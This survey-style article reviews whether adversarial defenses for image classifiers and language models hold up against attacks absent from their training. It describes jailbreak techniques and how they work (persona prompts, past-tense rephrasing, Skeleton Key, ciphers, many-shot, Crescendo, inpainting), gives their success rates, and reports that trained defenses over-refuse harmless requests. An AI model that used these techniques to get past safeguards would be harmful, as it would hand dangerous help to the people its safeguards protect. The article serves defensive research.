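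Wong and colleagues suspect that ordinary FGSM fails because it changes each value by the full limit or not at all, so the network is never trained on anything in between. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) disputes this. It found that the random start stops helping at larger limits and attributes the benefit to smaller changes, for which a single gradient is more accurate. The cause matters less to a tester than how easily the failure can be detected. Wong and colleagues could detect it by running a short PGD attack on a small batch of training images.

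### A benchmark of unforeseen attacks

All of these failures occurred within one L∞ limit. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, tested what happens outside it. They built a benchmark, ImageNet-UA, with six attacks that developers are meant to keep out of training. Four were new:

- JPEG alters an image's compressed data instead of its pixels.
- Fog adds a fog-like pattern.
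- Snow adds flakes and adjusts their brightness and direction.
- Gabor covers the image with a striped texture.

The other two were a method that warps the image and an improved L1 attack. Each attack is optimized against the network under test, so it is far more harmful than random fog or snow.

Comparing different types of attack is difficult because their sizes are on different scales. Garaev, Rasheed and Khan (2023), in *Not So Robust After All*, found that a network trained on L2 attacks kept 82% accuracy under an L2 attack of size 0.25 but only 6% under an L∞ attack of size 0.25. They concluded that L∞ attacks are more dangerous, but most of the drop probably came from the attack's size rather than its type. An L∞ limit of 0.25 lets an attacker change every value by a quarter of its range. On a CIFAR-10 image, the total change, measured in L2, can be about 55 times the L2 attack's limit.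 Even a network trained on L∞ attacks had only 5% accuracy under the same L∞ attack.

Kang and colleagues dealt with this by testing each attack at six sizes. They added up the network's accuracy over the six sizes, divided the total by the sum of the best accuracies that networks trained on that attack had reached, and multiplied by 100. A score of 100 means that the network did as well as if its developer had known the attack in advance. They trained 48 networks on different attacks and sizes. The table gives some of their results for a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with attack sizes on the 0–255 scale.

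| Training attack | Accuracy on unaltered images (%) | Score on L∞ attacks | Average score on the six held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, size 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, size 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L∞, size 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, size 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L∞, size 16, and L2, size 4,800 | 68.4 | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Training on L∞ attacks at size 4 tripled the score on held-out attacks but left a 30-point gap between that score and the L∞ score. Increasing the training size from 4 to 16 raised the L∞ score by 17 points and lowered the held-out score by about 5, so a developer who tested only on L∞ attacks would have chosen the size-16 network, even though it did worse on the other attacks.

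Kang and colleagues interpret the fall as the network fitting L∞ changes at the expense of other attacks. A simpler explanation for part of the fall is that the network may have become worse at recognizing images in general. Between sizes 4 and 16, its accuracy on unaltered images fell by 11%, about the same proportion as its held-out score. This can't explain the whole fall, because the network trained on L2 attacks had similar accuracy on unaltered images and a much higher held-out score.

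AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary image edits instead of attacks, raised a standard network's held-out score from 13.2 to 23.2 without reducing its accuracy on unaltered images. Adversarial training gave far more protection, but AugMix does not depend on which attacks the developer knows.

These experiments establish cause and effect better than comparisons of finished products can, because the researchers know which attacks each network has seen. But researchers also designed the held-out attacks. Kang and colleagues wanted attacks that work on any image and that a program can optimize quickly with gradients. They contrast these with earlier attacks that used eyeglass frames or patches on stop signs, which require someone to make a physical object and work only on certain kinds of image. These requirements are sensible for a benchmark, but someone attacking a real system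 may not share them. Although a low score shows that robustness does not extend even to these six attacks, we can't infer from a high score how the network would cope with attacks that no researcher has thought of or that do not fit the benchmark. The average also gives the six attacks equal weight, regardless of how often anyone would use each one.

### Training on several attacks or on a broader one

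An obvious response is to train on several attacks at once. In 2019 Tramèr and Boneh studied the trade-offs between types of perturbation and proposed two ways to do this. AVG minimizes the average loss over the known attacks, and MAX minimizes the loss under whichever attack is worst for each image.

Kang and colleagues got disappointing results with the MAX method. Adding L∞ attacks to L2 training doubled the computation and raised the best held-out score only from 50.7 to 50.9. Some combinations lowered scores against attacks used in training. Adding L∞ attacks to training on warped images lowered the score against warping from 81 to 65, and adding them to L1 training lowered the L1 score from 81 to 72.

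*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) compared AVG and MAX on CIFAR-10 with four known attacks: L2, L∞, a spatial attack that shifts pixels slightly, and recoloring. Average accuracy over the four was almost the same, 54.5% for AVG and 54.2% for MAX. Union accuracy, which counts only images labeled correctly under every attack, was 30.4% for AVG and 37.4% for MAX. So even when the developer trained on all four attacks, an attacker who could choose among them would succeed on more than six images in ten.

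Laidlaw and colleagues (2021) instead trained on one much broader attack, which can combine pixel changes, warping and recoloring in any way as long as the altered image looks similar to the original. They measured similarity with LPIPS, a perceptual distance that compares another network's internal responses to the two images. This kind of training produced the 27.8% accuracy in the 2022 experiments on unforeseen attacks.

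We may not learn much about unforeseen attacks from such a result. If *S* contains every change that looks small, it already contains many of the warped and recolored images in the test, even if nobody used those attacks by name during training. *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training* (Azizmalayeri and Rohban, 2021) gives this as the reason to expect robustness to unseen attacks. A developer may not mind the overlap, since the aim is broad protection, but it makes the test weaker evidence about attacks that are missing from a collection.

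Azizmalayeri and Rohban also found that the perceptual distance may not be the most important factor. Laidlaw and colleagues had made their method faster by replacing the strict limit on the size of the change with a penalty, so that the training attack maximizes the loss minus a constant times that size. Azizmalayeri and Rohban kept a similar penalty but measured size by the ordinary L2 norm. Their method's average accuracy against unseen attacks was higher than that of the best existing methods, by 5.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 points on the 100-class ImageNet subset. They tuned all the methods to similar accuracy on unaltered images, which makes the comparison fairer.

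With a penalty, images that the network labels confidently get larger changes. This may be why training carried over better to other attacks, although Azizmalayeri and Rohban offer only a partial theoretical argument for this.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

The gap remains large for ordinary adversarial training. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on L2 attacks alone and tested it on the same four attacks. They then repeated the training with a penalty on how far an attack can move the network's raw outputs, which is a variant of the variation penalty from the 2022 paper. Their theoretical argument for the penalty does not require the new attack to include the old one.

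| Accuracy (%) | L2 training | L2 training with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 91.2 | 89.4 |
| L2 attack | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| L∞ attack | 28.4 | 34.0 |
| Recoloring | 44.9 | 65.5 |
| Spatial attack | 2.1 | 48.2 |
| All four (union) | 1.2 | 31.3 |

Without the penalty, results on the L2 test were almost useless for predicting how easily the spatial attack would succeed. Adding the penalty brought a network trained only on L2 attacks within about six points of the 37.4% that MAX training reached with all four attacks. The penalty roughly doubled the training time but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by less than two points.

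This result is encouraging, but it depends heavily on the strength of the penalty. When Dai and colleagues halved the penalty in another experiment, accuracy on unaltered images and under L2 attack hardly changed, but accuracy under the spatial attack was 17% instead of 48%. A developer who could test only with L2 attacks could not have known which setting was better.

Results were also much worse on a longer list of twelve attacks, which included versions of Snow, JPEG and Gabor. The network trained on L2 attacks alone had an average accuracy of 44%, but it classified only 0.1% of images correctly under all twelve. The best penalty raised this to 6.2%. The best result starting from L∞ training was 8.4%.

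A developer can retrain a network on each new attack as it appears, but this can make the network less robust to earlier attacks. When Dai and colleagues retrained the L2 network on the spatial attack alone, its accuracy under L2 attack fell from 69.7% to 45.5%. They then retrained it on L∞ attacks, and its accuracy under the spatial attack fell from 54.5% to 11.2%. A developer who tested only on the newest attack would see an improvement each time.

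The penalty reduced these losses to about 8 and 14 points. Combining it with a method that also replays older attacks gave a union accuracy of 34.9% after all four attacks had been introduced, with 27 hours of training. MAX training from scratch did slightly better but took 61 hours. On the other two datasets tested, training from scratch had a clearer advantage.

How well robustness carries over to other attacks also depends on the network. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) further trained 40 pretrained networks in 1,440 configurations, always on L∞ attacks, then tested them on L1 and L2 attacks and on ordinary damage such as blur and snow. Convolutional networks, an older design that looks for local patterns, often did best when they had been pretrained on large labeled datasets. Two developers who train different networks on the same attacks could therefore end up with quite different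 protection against other attacks.

Much other recent work still concerns attacks that the developer knows about. *S2O* (2026) reports the best union accuracy so far on L1, L2 and L∞ attacks, but its training method is designed for multiple norms. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) notes that trade-offs between types of robustness persist and that computing every attack at every training step takes a lot of computation as the list of attacks grows.

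Scores from different papers are not always comparable. *Generalist++* (2025) uses "union" to mean the average of accuracy under L2 and L∞ attacks. By that definition, Dai and colleagues' network trained only on L2 attacks would score 49%, although it withstands both attacks on at most 28% of images.

Held-out attacks also lose their value as researchers start to train on them. Kang and colleagues advised against training on their six attacks so that the benchmark would still test robustness to unforeseen attacks. By 2021 Azizmalayeri and Rohban were using JPEG training for comparison, because earlier studies had found that it carried over to other attacks unusually well. By 2025 Dai and colleagues were retraining networks on Snow. Both groups had good reasons, but researchers must devise new held-out attacks to test networks trained this way.

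## Experiments with language models: learning from some jailbreaks and facing others

Researchers can also hold out attack families when they test language models, but the results are harder to interpret. Image attacks have a size limit, so researchers know which changes the training covered. Jailbreaks have no such measure, so a test on a "new" jailbreak may be easy or hard depending on how much that jailbreak has in common with the ones in training.

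How well a defense handles new jailbreaks also depends on what it learned from the reported ones. Suppose someone reports a prompt that tells a model to play Max, an AI without rules, who explains how to break into a neighbor's house. If a defense learned only the exact wording, an attacker can get past it by renaming Max. If it learned a surface feature, such as the phrase "without rules", it will catch other prompts with that phrase but may also block a teacher asking about a classroom without rules. A defense that learned the technique will recognize invented personas in general, and one that learned the harmful aim will refuse to help with burglary even when someone asks in a way nobody has reported.

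A defense that has learned to recognize the aims of past attacks can still miss an attack with a new aim. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen et al., 2026) describes a guardrail that the security company Sangfor runs for its customers. Some of the harmful requests it missed used a new disguise for a familiar aim. Others were plainly worded but concerned something absent from its training, such as help with gambling.

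### Past-tense requests

*Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2025) tested a very small change of form, turning requests for instructions into questions about how people used to do the same thing. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote each of 100 harmful requests 20 times, and the attack counted as a success if at least one of the 20 replies was harmful. The table gives success rates for some of the models, as judged by GPT-4.

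| Model | Direct request (%) | Past tense (%) | Future tense (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0 | 27 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 53 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 74 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 88 | 61 |
| o1-preview | 2 | 78 | 56 |
| R2D2 | 23 | 98 | 94 |

The 20 attempts explain only part of the increase, since a single past-tense attempt worked on GPT-4o 57% of the time. The developers of the model R2D2 had trained it against GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of characters to add to a request. That training gave it almost no protection against past-tense requests.

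Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tried GCG strings that other researchers had published. With Llama-3 70B as the judge, these succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% of requests to the newer GPT-4o. With the same judge, the past-tense attack succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% of requests to GPT-4o. Anyone who tested only with the published strings would have concluded that GPT-4o was far more robust, when it was more vulnerable to the simpler past-tense attack.

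These rates may overstate the harm. The two judges disagreed considerably, and many of the o1 models' answers were too general to be much use to an attacker. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the past tense may work better than the future because refusal training includes more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events than about the past, or because models treat questions about the past as history. Treating them as history would be sensible for most such questions, so the weakness would be harder to fix without blocking historians.

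They did find a fix for this attack. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, mixed with ordinary conversations, and tested it on the other 50 requests. When refusals made up 2% of the training data, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 24%. At 5% it fell to zero, but the model then refused 22% of harmless requests on similar topics, up from 3% before training. The protection carried over to requests the model had not seen, so it had learned something about the technique, but someone had to discover the past-tense attack before anyone could train against it.

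A developer could instead try to remove differences of form before judging a request. In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) compared attacks that had the same meaning but different structures, such as one message or several, and found that models handled some structures less safely than others. They built a guardrail that rewrites each input into a structure that is easier to assess. The guardrail improved refusals of harmful inputs without causing more refusals of harmless ones. This approach doesn't require examples of each new disguise, but the rewriter must be able to identify the underlying request.

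### Keyword and position shortcuts

Some defenses learn features that happen to be common in reported attacks. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, looked for such shortcuts using only harmless prompts, so every refusal was a mistake. They tested two ways of training a model to resist prompt injection. StruQ teaches the model to separate trusted instructions from other text using special markers, and SecAlign teaches it to prefer answers that ignore injected commands.

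The attacks in the training data often come at the end of a prompt. Li and colleagues therefore put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt and compared how often the model refused each. An ordinary Llama-3 model refused 0.5% of the first questions and 4% of the second. After StruQ training, it refused 6% of the first and 90% of the second. Such defenses are partly meant to make a model ignore a second instruction inside a retrieved document, but here the model refused harmless questions simply because they came later.

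Li and colleagues also tested guardrails on 113 harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks. LakeraGuard, a commercial guardrail, wrongly flagged 58.5% of these, compared with 9.1% of ordinary harmless prompts. This looks like a very large effect of a few words, but the two sets contained different prompts. A better test is to remove the words and leave the rest of each prompt alone:

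| Guardrail | Ordinary prompts flagged (%) | Prompts with trigger words flagged (%) | Same prompts without the words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LakeraGuard | 9.1 | 58.5 | 47.7 |
| ProtectAI-v2 | 13.8 | 53.9 | 23.8 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 7.4 | 11.5 | 1.7 |

The words account for about 30 points of ProtectAI-v2's 40-point increase but only 11 of LakeraGuard's 49. Something else in those prompts must have caused most of LakeraGuard's increase. These guardrails were flagging text that resembled an attack but wasn't one.

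*The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) tried to test whether defenses miss attacks without the usual words, which false alarms do not prove. It used 289 attacks, many of which avoided obvious keywords by encoding the instruction or presenting it as part of a novel or a software test. An ordinary Llama-3 model refused 82.7% of them. Versions trained against attacks with StruQ and SecAlign refused 37.4% and 26.7%, so the training appeared to have made the model much less safe. The share of encoded attacks that got through rose from 14% to 86% with StruQ and 81% with SecAlign.

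However, the way Li and Zhao chose the attacks accounts for much of this drop. They picked 160 of the 289 because an ordinary model had refused them and a defended one had complied, and the other 129 because they had beaten several defenses. The 160 make up 55% of the set, and the refusal rate fell by 45 points with StruQ and 56 with SecAlign. They state that the set is meant to show which kinds of failure occur, not how common they are. It establishes that training can make a model comply with attacks it used to refuse, but a fair estimate of how often this happens would need attacks chosen without looking at the results.

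Comparing groups within the set is somewhat more informative. Among 61 harmless technical documents, the SecAlign version refused 1 of the 30 that used words like "override" in a general context and 14 of the 31 that used them in a security context. The StruQ version refused about 70% of each group, including an explanation of how to ignore spaces when comparing files. So the two versions seem to have learned different shortcuts, and SecAlign's seems to depend on a combination of topic and keyword.

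Li and Zhao also tested Meta's own version of SecAlign on 1,000 prompts, half of them attacks. The defense let through 2.8% of the attacks that told it to drop its restrictions and 53.4% of those that simply made a harmful request. Li and Zhao conclude that it depends on jailbreak keywords. The gap may also arise because SecAlign was designed to resist injected commands, which is a different task from refusing harmful requests. Either way, the overall score will depend heavily on the mix of attacks in the test.

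### Adversarially trained models on a held-out attack

*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) compared several forms of adversarial training on the same attacks. A language model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) changes those numbers instead of writing jailbreaks. It picks the changes that most encourage a harmful answer, then trains the model to refuse anyway. MixAT combines this with actual attack prompts, including GCG strings.

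One of the test attacks, inpainting, uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. The attacker supplies the start of a harmful answer, and the diffusion model writes prompts that might naturally come before it. These prompts tend to work on many models because they do not exploit any one model's quirks.

Hu and colleagues also used inpainting prompts for training. Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), applies the CAT procedure to these prompts, and a simpler version trains on the prompts alone. The table shows the ASR on 100 harmful requests to Llama-3-8B. PAIR is the rewriting attack described earlier, and best-of-N tries many random variations of a prompt. The last column counts a request as broken if any attack in the study worked on it.

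| Training (ASR, %) | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| MixAT | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 |
| Inpainting prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 |

MixAT would have looked nearly unbreakable in a test without inpainting. The model trained only on inpainting prompts had a fairly low ASR on inpainting but 88% on best-of-N. Much like the image classifiers, each model did well on attacks similar to those it was trained on and badly on at least one other.

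DAT did best overall, but inpainting was no longer a held-out attack for it, so its 32% isn't comparable with MixAT's 77% as a measure of protection against unknown attacks. Hu and colleagues give past-tense and translated requests as examples of the failures they wanted to prevent, but their main results include neither. DAT also lowered the model's score for answering harmless requests that sound dangerous, from 66% to 46%, about the same as with CAT and MixAT.

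Their other experiments suggest which examples are worth collecting. Training on 16 different inpainting prompts per harmful request instead of 1 lowered the ASR on inpainting from 54% to 22%. But training on 16 prompts per request that failed even against an undefended model produced less robustness than training on a single prompt that worked. A large collection of failed attempts may therefore add less to a defense than its size suggests.

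### Rapid response to a few examples

If attackers will always find something new, a developer might do better to react quickly. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, measured how much a defense can learn from one or a few examples of a jailbreak. They used six techniques and prepared an unseen variant of each:

| Technique | Observed form | Unseen variant |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A language model keeps rewriting the request | Adds translated words, random characters and misspellings |
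| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a table or computer program to complete | Hides it in a paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | Asks the model to add a warning instead of refusing | Also tells it how to begin its answer |
| Many-shot | Fills the prompt with examples of harmful answers | Uses more examples |
| Crescendo | Approaches the topic gradually over several turns | Encodes the user's messages |
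| Cipher | Encodes the request in a Caesar cipher or character codes | Uses Morse code |

The experiment began with a system that had let some of these attacks through. Peng and colleagues gave the defense between 1 and 25 successful examples of each technique. In a step they call proliferation, a language model summarized the strategy in each example and wrote similar jailbreaks for other harmful requests, making 1,000 attempts per technique. Some attempts were poor copies, but together they gave the defense far more to learn from than the original examples.

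They used this material in five defenses:

- Regex writes text-matching rules that catch the examples but not a set of harmless prompts.
- Guard fine-tuning retrains the guardrail on the jailbreaks and an equal number of harmless prompts.
- Embedding trains a simple classifier on numerical summaries of the prompts.
- Guard few-shot shows the guardrail the five known jailbreaks most similar to each new input.
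- Defense prompt adds a reminder to the user's message, chosen because it stopped a similar jailbreak.

Peng and colleagues tested the defenses on three language models, each screened by Meta's Llama-Guard-2, and used different harmful requests for training and testing. Guard fine-tuning worked best. After one example of each technique, it cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on the observed forms and more than 15 on the unseen variants. They set the guard's threshold to keep the original refusal rate on the training data, so the improvement did not come simply from blocking more of everything. Refusals of ordinary user messages rose only slightly.

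The text-matching rules also cut the ASR more than 15-fold on the observed forms after one example, but they lost much more of their effect on the variants, as we would expect of a defense that learns wording. Proliferation was important for guard fine-tuning, whose average ASR over both tests was 12% with no generated examples and about 1.3% with 1,000 attempts per technique.

The defense had seen an example of every technique in the test, so the 15-fold figure does not measure protection against new attack families. Some variants were even more familiar than the table suggests, because ReNeLLM's observed attacks already used the translated words, random characters and misspellings that made the PAIR variant new. The experiment is good evidence that a defense can handle new versions and some new mixtures of techniques it has seen. Leaving out all examples of one technique and then testing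 on it would have shown whether the defense could also handle an unfamiliar technique.

The approach also depends on finding out about an attack in time. Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can identify harmful outputs after they occur. They note that this may be too late if a single answer can do great harm, and that monitoring works better if the people who find jailbreaks are mostly well-meaning and use methods similar to those of malicious users. This last condition amounts to assuming that reported attacks resemble unreported ones.

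Sangfor uses a similar process in a live product. Staff collect about 30 examples of a new technique from customers, internal testing, research papers and security forums, and language models turn these into about 4,000 training examples. Half are harmless requests, some written in the same unusual style, so that the guardrail does not learn to block the style. Ming and colleagues report that an update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. They also search user traffic automatically for groups of messages unlike anything in the training data, which can reveal new harmful topics that nobody has reported. They still rely on people to find new jailbreak techniques because they consider automatic detection unreliable.

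### Detectors that caught held-out families

Several studies have found much better protection against held-out families. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, trained BERT, a small language model, to tell jailbreaks from ordinary prompts, leaving out one family of jailbreaks at a time. The model caught between 92% and 100% of the jailbreaks in each of the five held-out families.

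The types were closely related, though. Three of them involved convincing the model that it had special privileges or was already jailbroken, so when one of these was held out, the detector still had two similar types to learn from. It did worst on ethical appeals, which argue that breaking the rules is morally right and which Hawkins and colleagues describe as the most distinct type. Another model had assigned most of the type labels with just over 80% accuracy, so the training data probably still included some examples of the held-out type. Nearly all the jailbreaks came from one collection, in which words like "ChatGPT" and "OpenAI" were common, so the detector may have learned the habits of the people who wrote them.

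*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports an even better result for AdvGuard, which detects attempts to make a model reveal its developer's hidden instructions. When the researchers held out each of four attack families in turn, AdvGuard caught 99.98% of the attacks on average, with no false alarms. All four families have the same narrow aim, so a detector that learned to recognize the aim would not need to have been trained on the technique. The attacks may also all have differed from the harmless prompts in some simpler way. In Fomin's classifiers, 28–44% of the most important features were shortcuts tied to particular datasets.

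*AttentionSwitch* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that a defense can learn the aim of an attack. The method adjusts selected attention heads, the parts of a model that control which earlier text it draws on. It rejected 96.6% of attacks on average when trained on GCG attacks, human-written jailbreaks and undisguised harmful requests, 96.4% when trained only on the undisguised requests, and 98.3% when trained only on the human-written jailbreaks. With each training set, the model refused about 10–11% of harmless requests in the test for over-refusal.

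Selective reporting would matter little if this held for all attacks, because the defense would not need any reported jailbreaks. But an average rejection rate can hide poor performance against one family of attacks, as MixAT's results show, and the past-tense study found that models trained to refuse direct requests often failed to refuse them when only the tense changed. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) found that LlamaGuard, which learned mainly from plainly worded harmful requests, stopped as few as 12% of attacks for some jailbreak methods absent from its training. The results probably differ because of both the training method and how thoroughly the test attacks disguise their aim.

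### Are new jailbreaks mostly combinations of old techniques?

Reported attacks would be more useful if new jailbreaks mostly reused parts of them. Dabas and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for this in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*. They used language models to extract 16,901 "skills" from 32 papers on jailbreak attacks. A skill is a single trick that an attack uses to get a harmful request past a model. Many skills were near-duplicates, so the team compressed the list into a dictionary of about 397.

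Dabas and colleagues then tested whether skills from older attacks could account for newer ones, using August 15, 2024 as the cutoff. They tried to reconstruct each skill in a later attack from a small number of skills in the earlier dictionary. If a few earlier skills are enough for a close reconstruction, the later attack contains little that is new. They found that this worked well for the later attacks, and that the reconstructions improved as the dictionary covered more earlier skills.

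They also trained models on many different combinations of skills, instead of on complete attacks from the papers. This made the models substantially more robust to attacks held out of training, including multi-turn ones, and the models refused few additional harmless requests. Covering more skills helped in a way that adding more examples did not. This experiment matters more to a developer than the reconstruction does, because it tests whether training on old techniques stops new attacks.

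Other researchers hold similar views about how people build attacks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a set of security tests for AI models, treats a typical jailbreak as a core strategy plus additions, such as a persona, an encoding or an appeal to false authority. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) argues that attackers succeed by recombining components, and that two injections with the same components are the same technique even if they share no wording. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), a project to turn published attacks into working code, notes that papers often present new jailbreaks as small variations in a prompt or program.

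Whether an attack counts as new depends partly on how generally one describes it. Phrasing a harmful request as a question about the past could count as an old trick, since it makes the request sound like history, much as people had long presented harmful requests as fiction or research. But models trained to refuse harmful requests still answered such questions. Existing defenses may therefore fail to stop an attack even when it can be accurately described in terms of older skills.

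A dictionary of 397 skills also allows more than 10 million combinations of three, even ignoring order and wording, so a close match to one of them may not be very surprising. The reconstruction would mean less if the dictionary described ordinary prompts equally well. And a developer can train on only a small fraction of the combinations. Maple and colleagues warn that patching the reported configuration of an attack may leave some requests open to other variants in the same family.

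The later attacks also came from published papers. Researchers tend to build on their colleagues' work, so we should expect their attacks to share parts. Someone who keeps an attack private has fewer reasons to build on published attacks. The August 2024 cutoff tests whether older published attacks help predict newer published ones, and the answer may differ for unpublished attacks.

Large benchmarks have the same limitation. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry group that develops standard tests for AI, aims to cover the attacks in the published literature and develops no new ones. The group keeps its selection of attacks secret, which makes it harder for developers to train on the exact test. But a defense trained on the same literature would still have an advantage on the benchmark that it lacks against unreported attacks.

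Chat logs provide a partial check because the users did not choose to report anything. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) searched two large collections of chatbot conversations for jailbreak attempts. The researchers kept prompts that came from conversations flagged by OpenAI's moderation system and also got harmful answers from a lightly protected model. GPT-4 then listed the tactics in each of the roughly 16,900 remaining prompts. Merging similar descriptions left 5,688 tactics, compared with 118 to 162 for each of three automated attack methods from research papers.

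Much of that difference is due to sample size, since they examined only about 400 prompts from each automated method. A fairer comparison is with 666 jailbreak prompts that people wrote and shared online, which contained 510 tactics. People therefore seem to use a wider range of tactics than any one published algorithm, though the literature as a whole would cover more tactics than these three algorithms do.

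The logs also support the idea of recombination. A typical prompt used about six tactics, and the researchers made effective new attacks by asking a language model to combine tactics from the list. Against GPT-4, these attacks succeeded on 79.9% of harmful requests, about the same as PAIR's 78.6%, but with a greater variety of tactics.

We can use the two sets of logs for a rough capture-recapture estimate of the total number of tactics. One contained 2,526 tactics and the other 3,903, but the combined list has only 5,688, so about 741 were in both. The Chapman formula gives a total of about 13,300, which would mean that more than half of the tactics are missing from both logs. The true number could be much lower, because GPT-4 may have described the same tactic differently in different prompts, making the overlap look too small. It could also be higher, because both logs leave out attacks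 that the moderation system failed to flag.

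## Tests of finished safeguards on newer and newly written attacks

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose which attacks a model would learn from. People who test a finished safeguard often don't know what its developer trained it on, so they look for attacks it probably hasn't seen, either by using ones that appeared after the training or by writing their own. These tests are closer to what a safeguard faces in use, but when it does worse on the new attacks, it's harder to tell why.

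### A detector facing ten months of jailbreaks

For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. They fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to detect jailbreaks using the first month of data, then left it unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

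The detector still caught over 94% of jailbreaks at the end, which suggests that the later ones had a lot in common with the earlier ones. But jailbreaks that were popular in the first month could stay in the data for months afterward, so the miss rate for actually new techniques was probably higher than 5.5%.

Piet and colleagues then had the detector label each week's new prompts as jailbreaks or harmless, and retrained it on those labels as if they were all correct. This method, called self-labeling, needs no human labels after the first month. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of harmless prompts, the detector missed about 4% of jailbreaks over the whole period without retraining, and 0.3% with either self-labeling or retraining on correct labels.

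Self-labeling can work because a new jailbreak often keeps parts of an older one. If the detector recognizes the old part, it labels the whole prompt as a jailbreak, and the next round of training teaches the detector the new part as well. But if nothing in the prompt is familiar, the detector labels it harmless and then trains on that wrong label.

The method's results also depended on how much human-labeled data it started with. When the detector began with one week of human labels instead of a month, and the threshold allowed 1% false alarms, self-labeling caught 97.5% of jailbreaks, compared with 98.0% for a detector that never retrained.

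Piet and colleagues used GCG, the automated attack described earlier, and AutoDAN, another automated method, to test completely new attacks. They counted only prompts that had made a language model give a harmful answer. The self-labeling detector caught 14% of the GCG prompts and 10% of the AutoDAN prompts, compared with 99.7% of the jailbreaks in the main dataset.

### How votes and exclusions shaped the data

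Researchers had published GCG and AutoDAN in 2023, but the dataset lacked both because Piet and colleagues had limited it to handwritten attacks that work in a single message and can carry any harmful request. They reasoned that optimized attacks were less common and took more expertise, and that single-purpose jailbreaks took more effort because nobody can reuse them. For the detector, all the excluded attacks therefore had a reporting probability of zero.

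Most of the included jailbreaks came from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them. Piet and colleagues recovered 188 archived copies of the site, which contained 76 usable jailbreaks. They drew ten a day at random, weighting by total votes half the time and by how fast votes were rising the other half. This was meant to imitate beginners, who use well-known jailbreaks, and experienced users, who follow trends. They paired each draw with its own harmful request. Two of the 76 were never drawn, so 74 texts produced about 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks.

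Votes were a reasonable substitute for real traffic, which companies keep private. But they measure popularity among visitors to one site, and a jailbreak that its inventor never posted gets no votes. The dataset also introduces each jailbreak on the day its vote total peaked, so it omits the earlier period when only a few people knew about the jailbreak.

The other 900 jailbreaks came from JailbreakHub, a collection of prompts from Reddit, Discord and two prompt-sharing sites. Piet and colleagues began with 2,674 distinct prompts and removed 1,036 single-purpose ones from one of the sites, more than they kept. Many of the removed prompts were long stories meant to get explicit content out of weakly protected models, so they may not matter much to a company worried about weapons. Still, they cast some doubt on Piet and colleagues' belief that most jailbreaks in use are general-purpose.

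The harmless prompts came from ordinary chatbot conversations, so the detector could also have learned to tell the sources apart, as Fomin's classifiers did. This would make all the miss rates in the main dataset too low.

### Detecting an attack by its effect

Piet and colleagues also built a second system, active monitoring, which doesn't need examples of jailbreaks. It starts when a moderation tool flags a model's answer as harmful. A language model then separates the user's prompt into the harmful request and the text around it. The system puts ten other harmful requests into that text and sends the resulting prompts to a small model. If the answers include at least five different kinds of harm, the surrounding text is probably a jailbreak, because it works with different requests.

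Active monitoring caught 79% of the GCG prompts and 51% of the AutoDAN prompts that had drawn harmful answers. On the main dataset, it caught 95.9% of such jailbreaks, with a false alarm rate of 1%. It did worse than self-labeling there, but its performance stayed constant over the ten months.

This detector also misses some attacks. It will usually miss a single-purpose jailbreak, because the jailbreak will fail the test with other requests. It also acts only after the model has produced a harmful answer. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to bring new techniques to the attention of human analysts, who could add examples to the other detector's training data.

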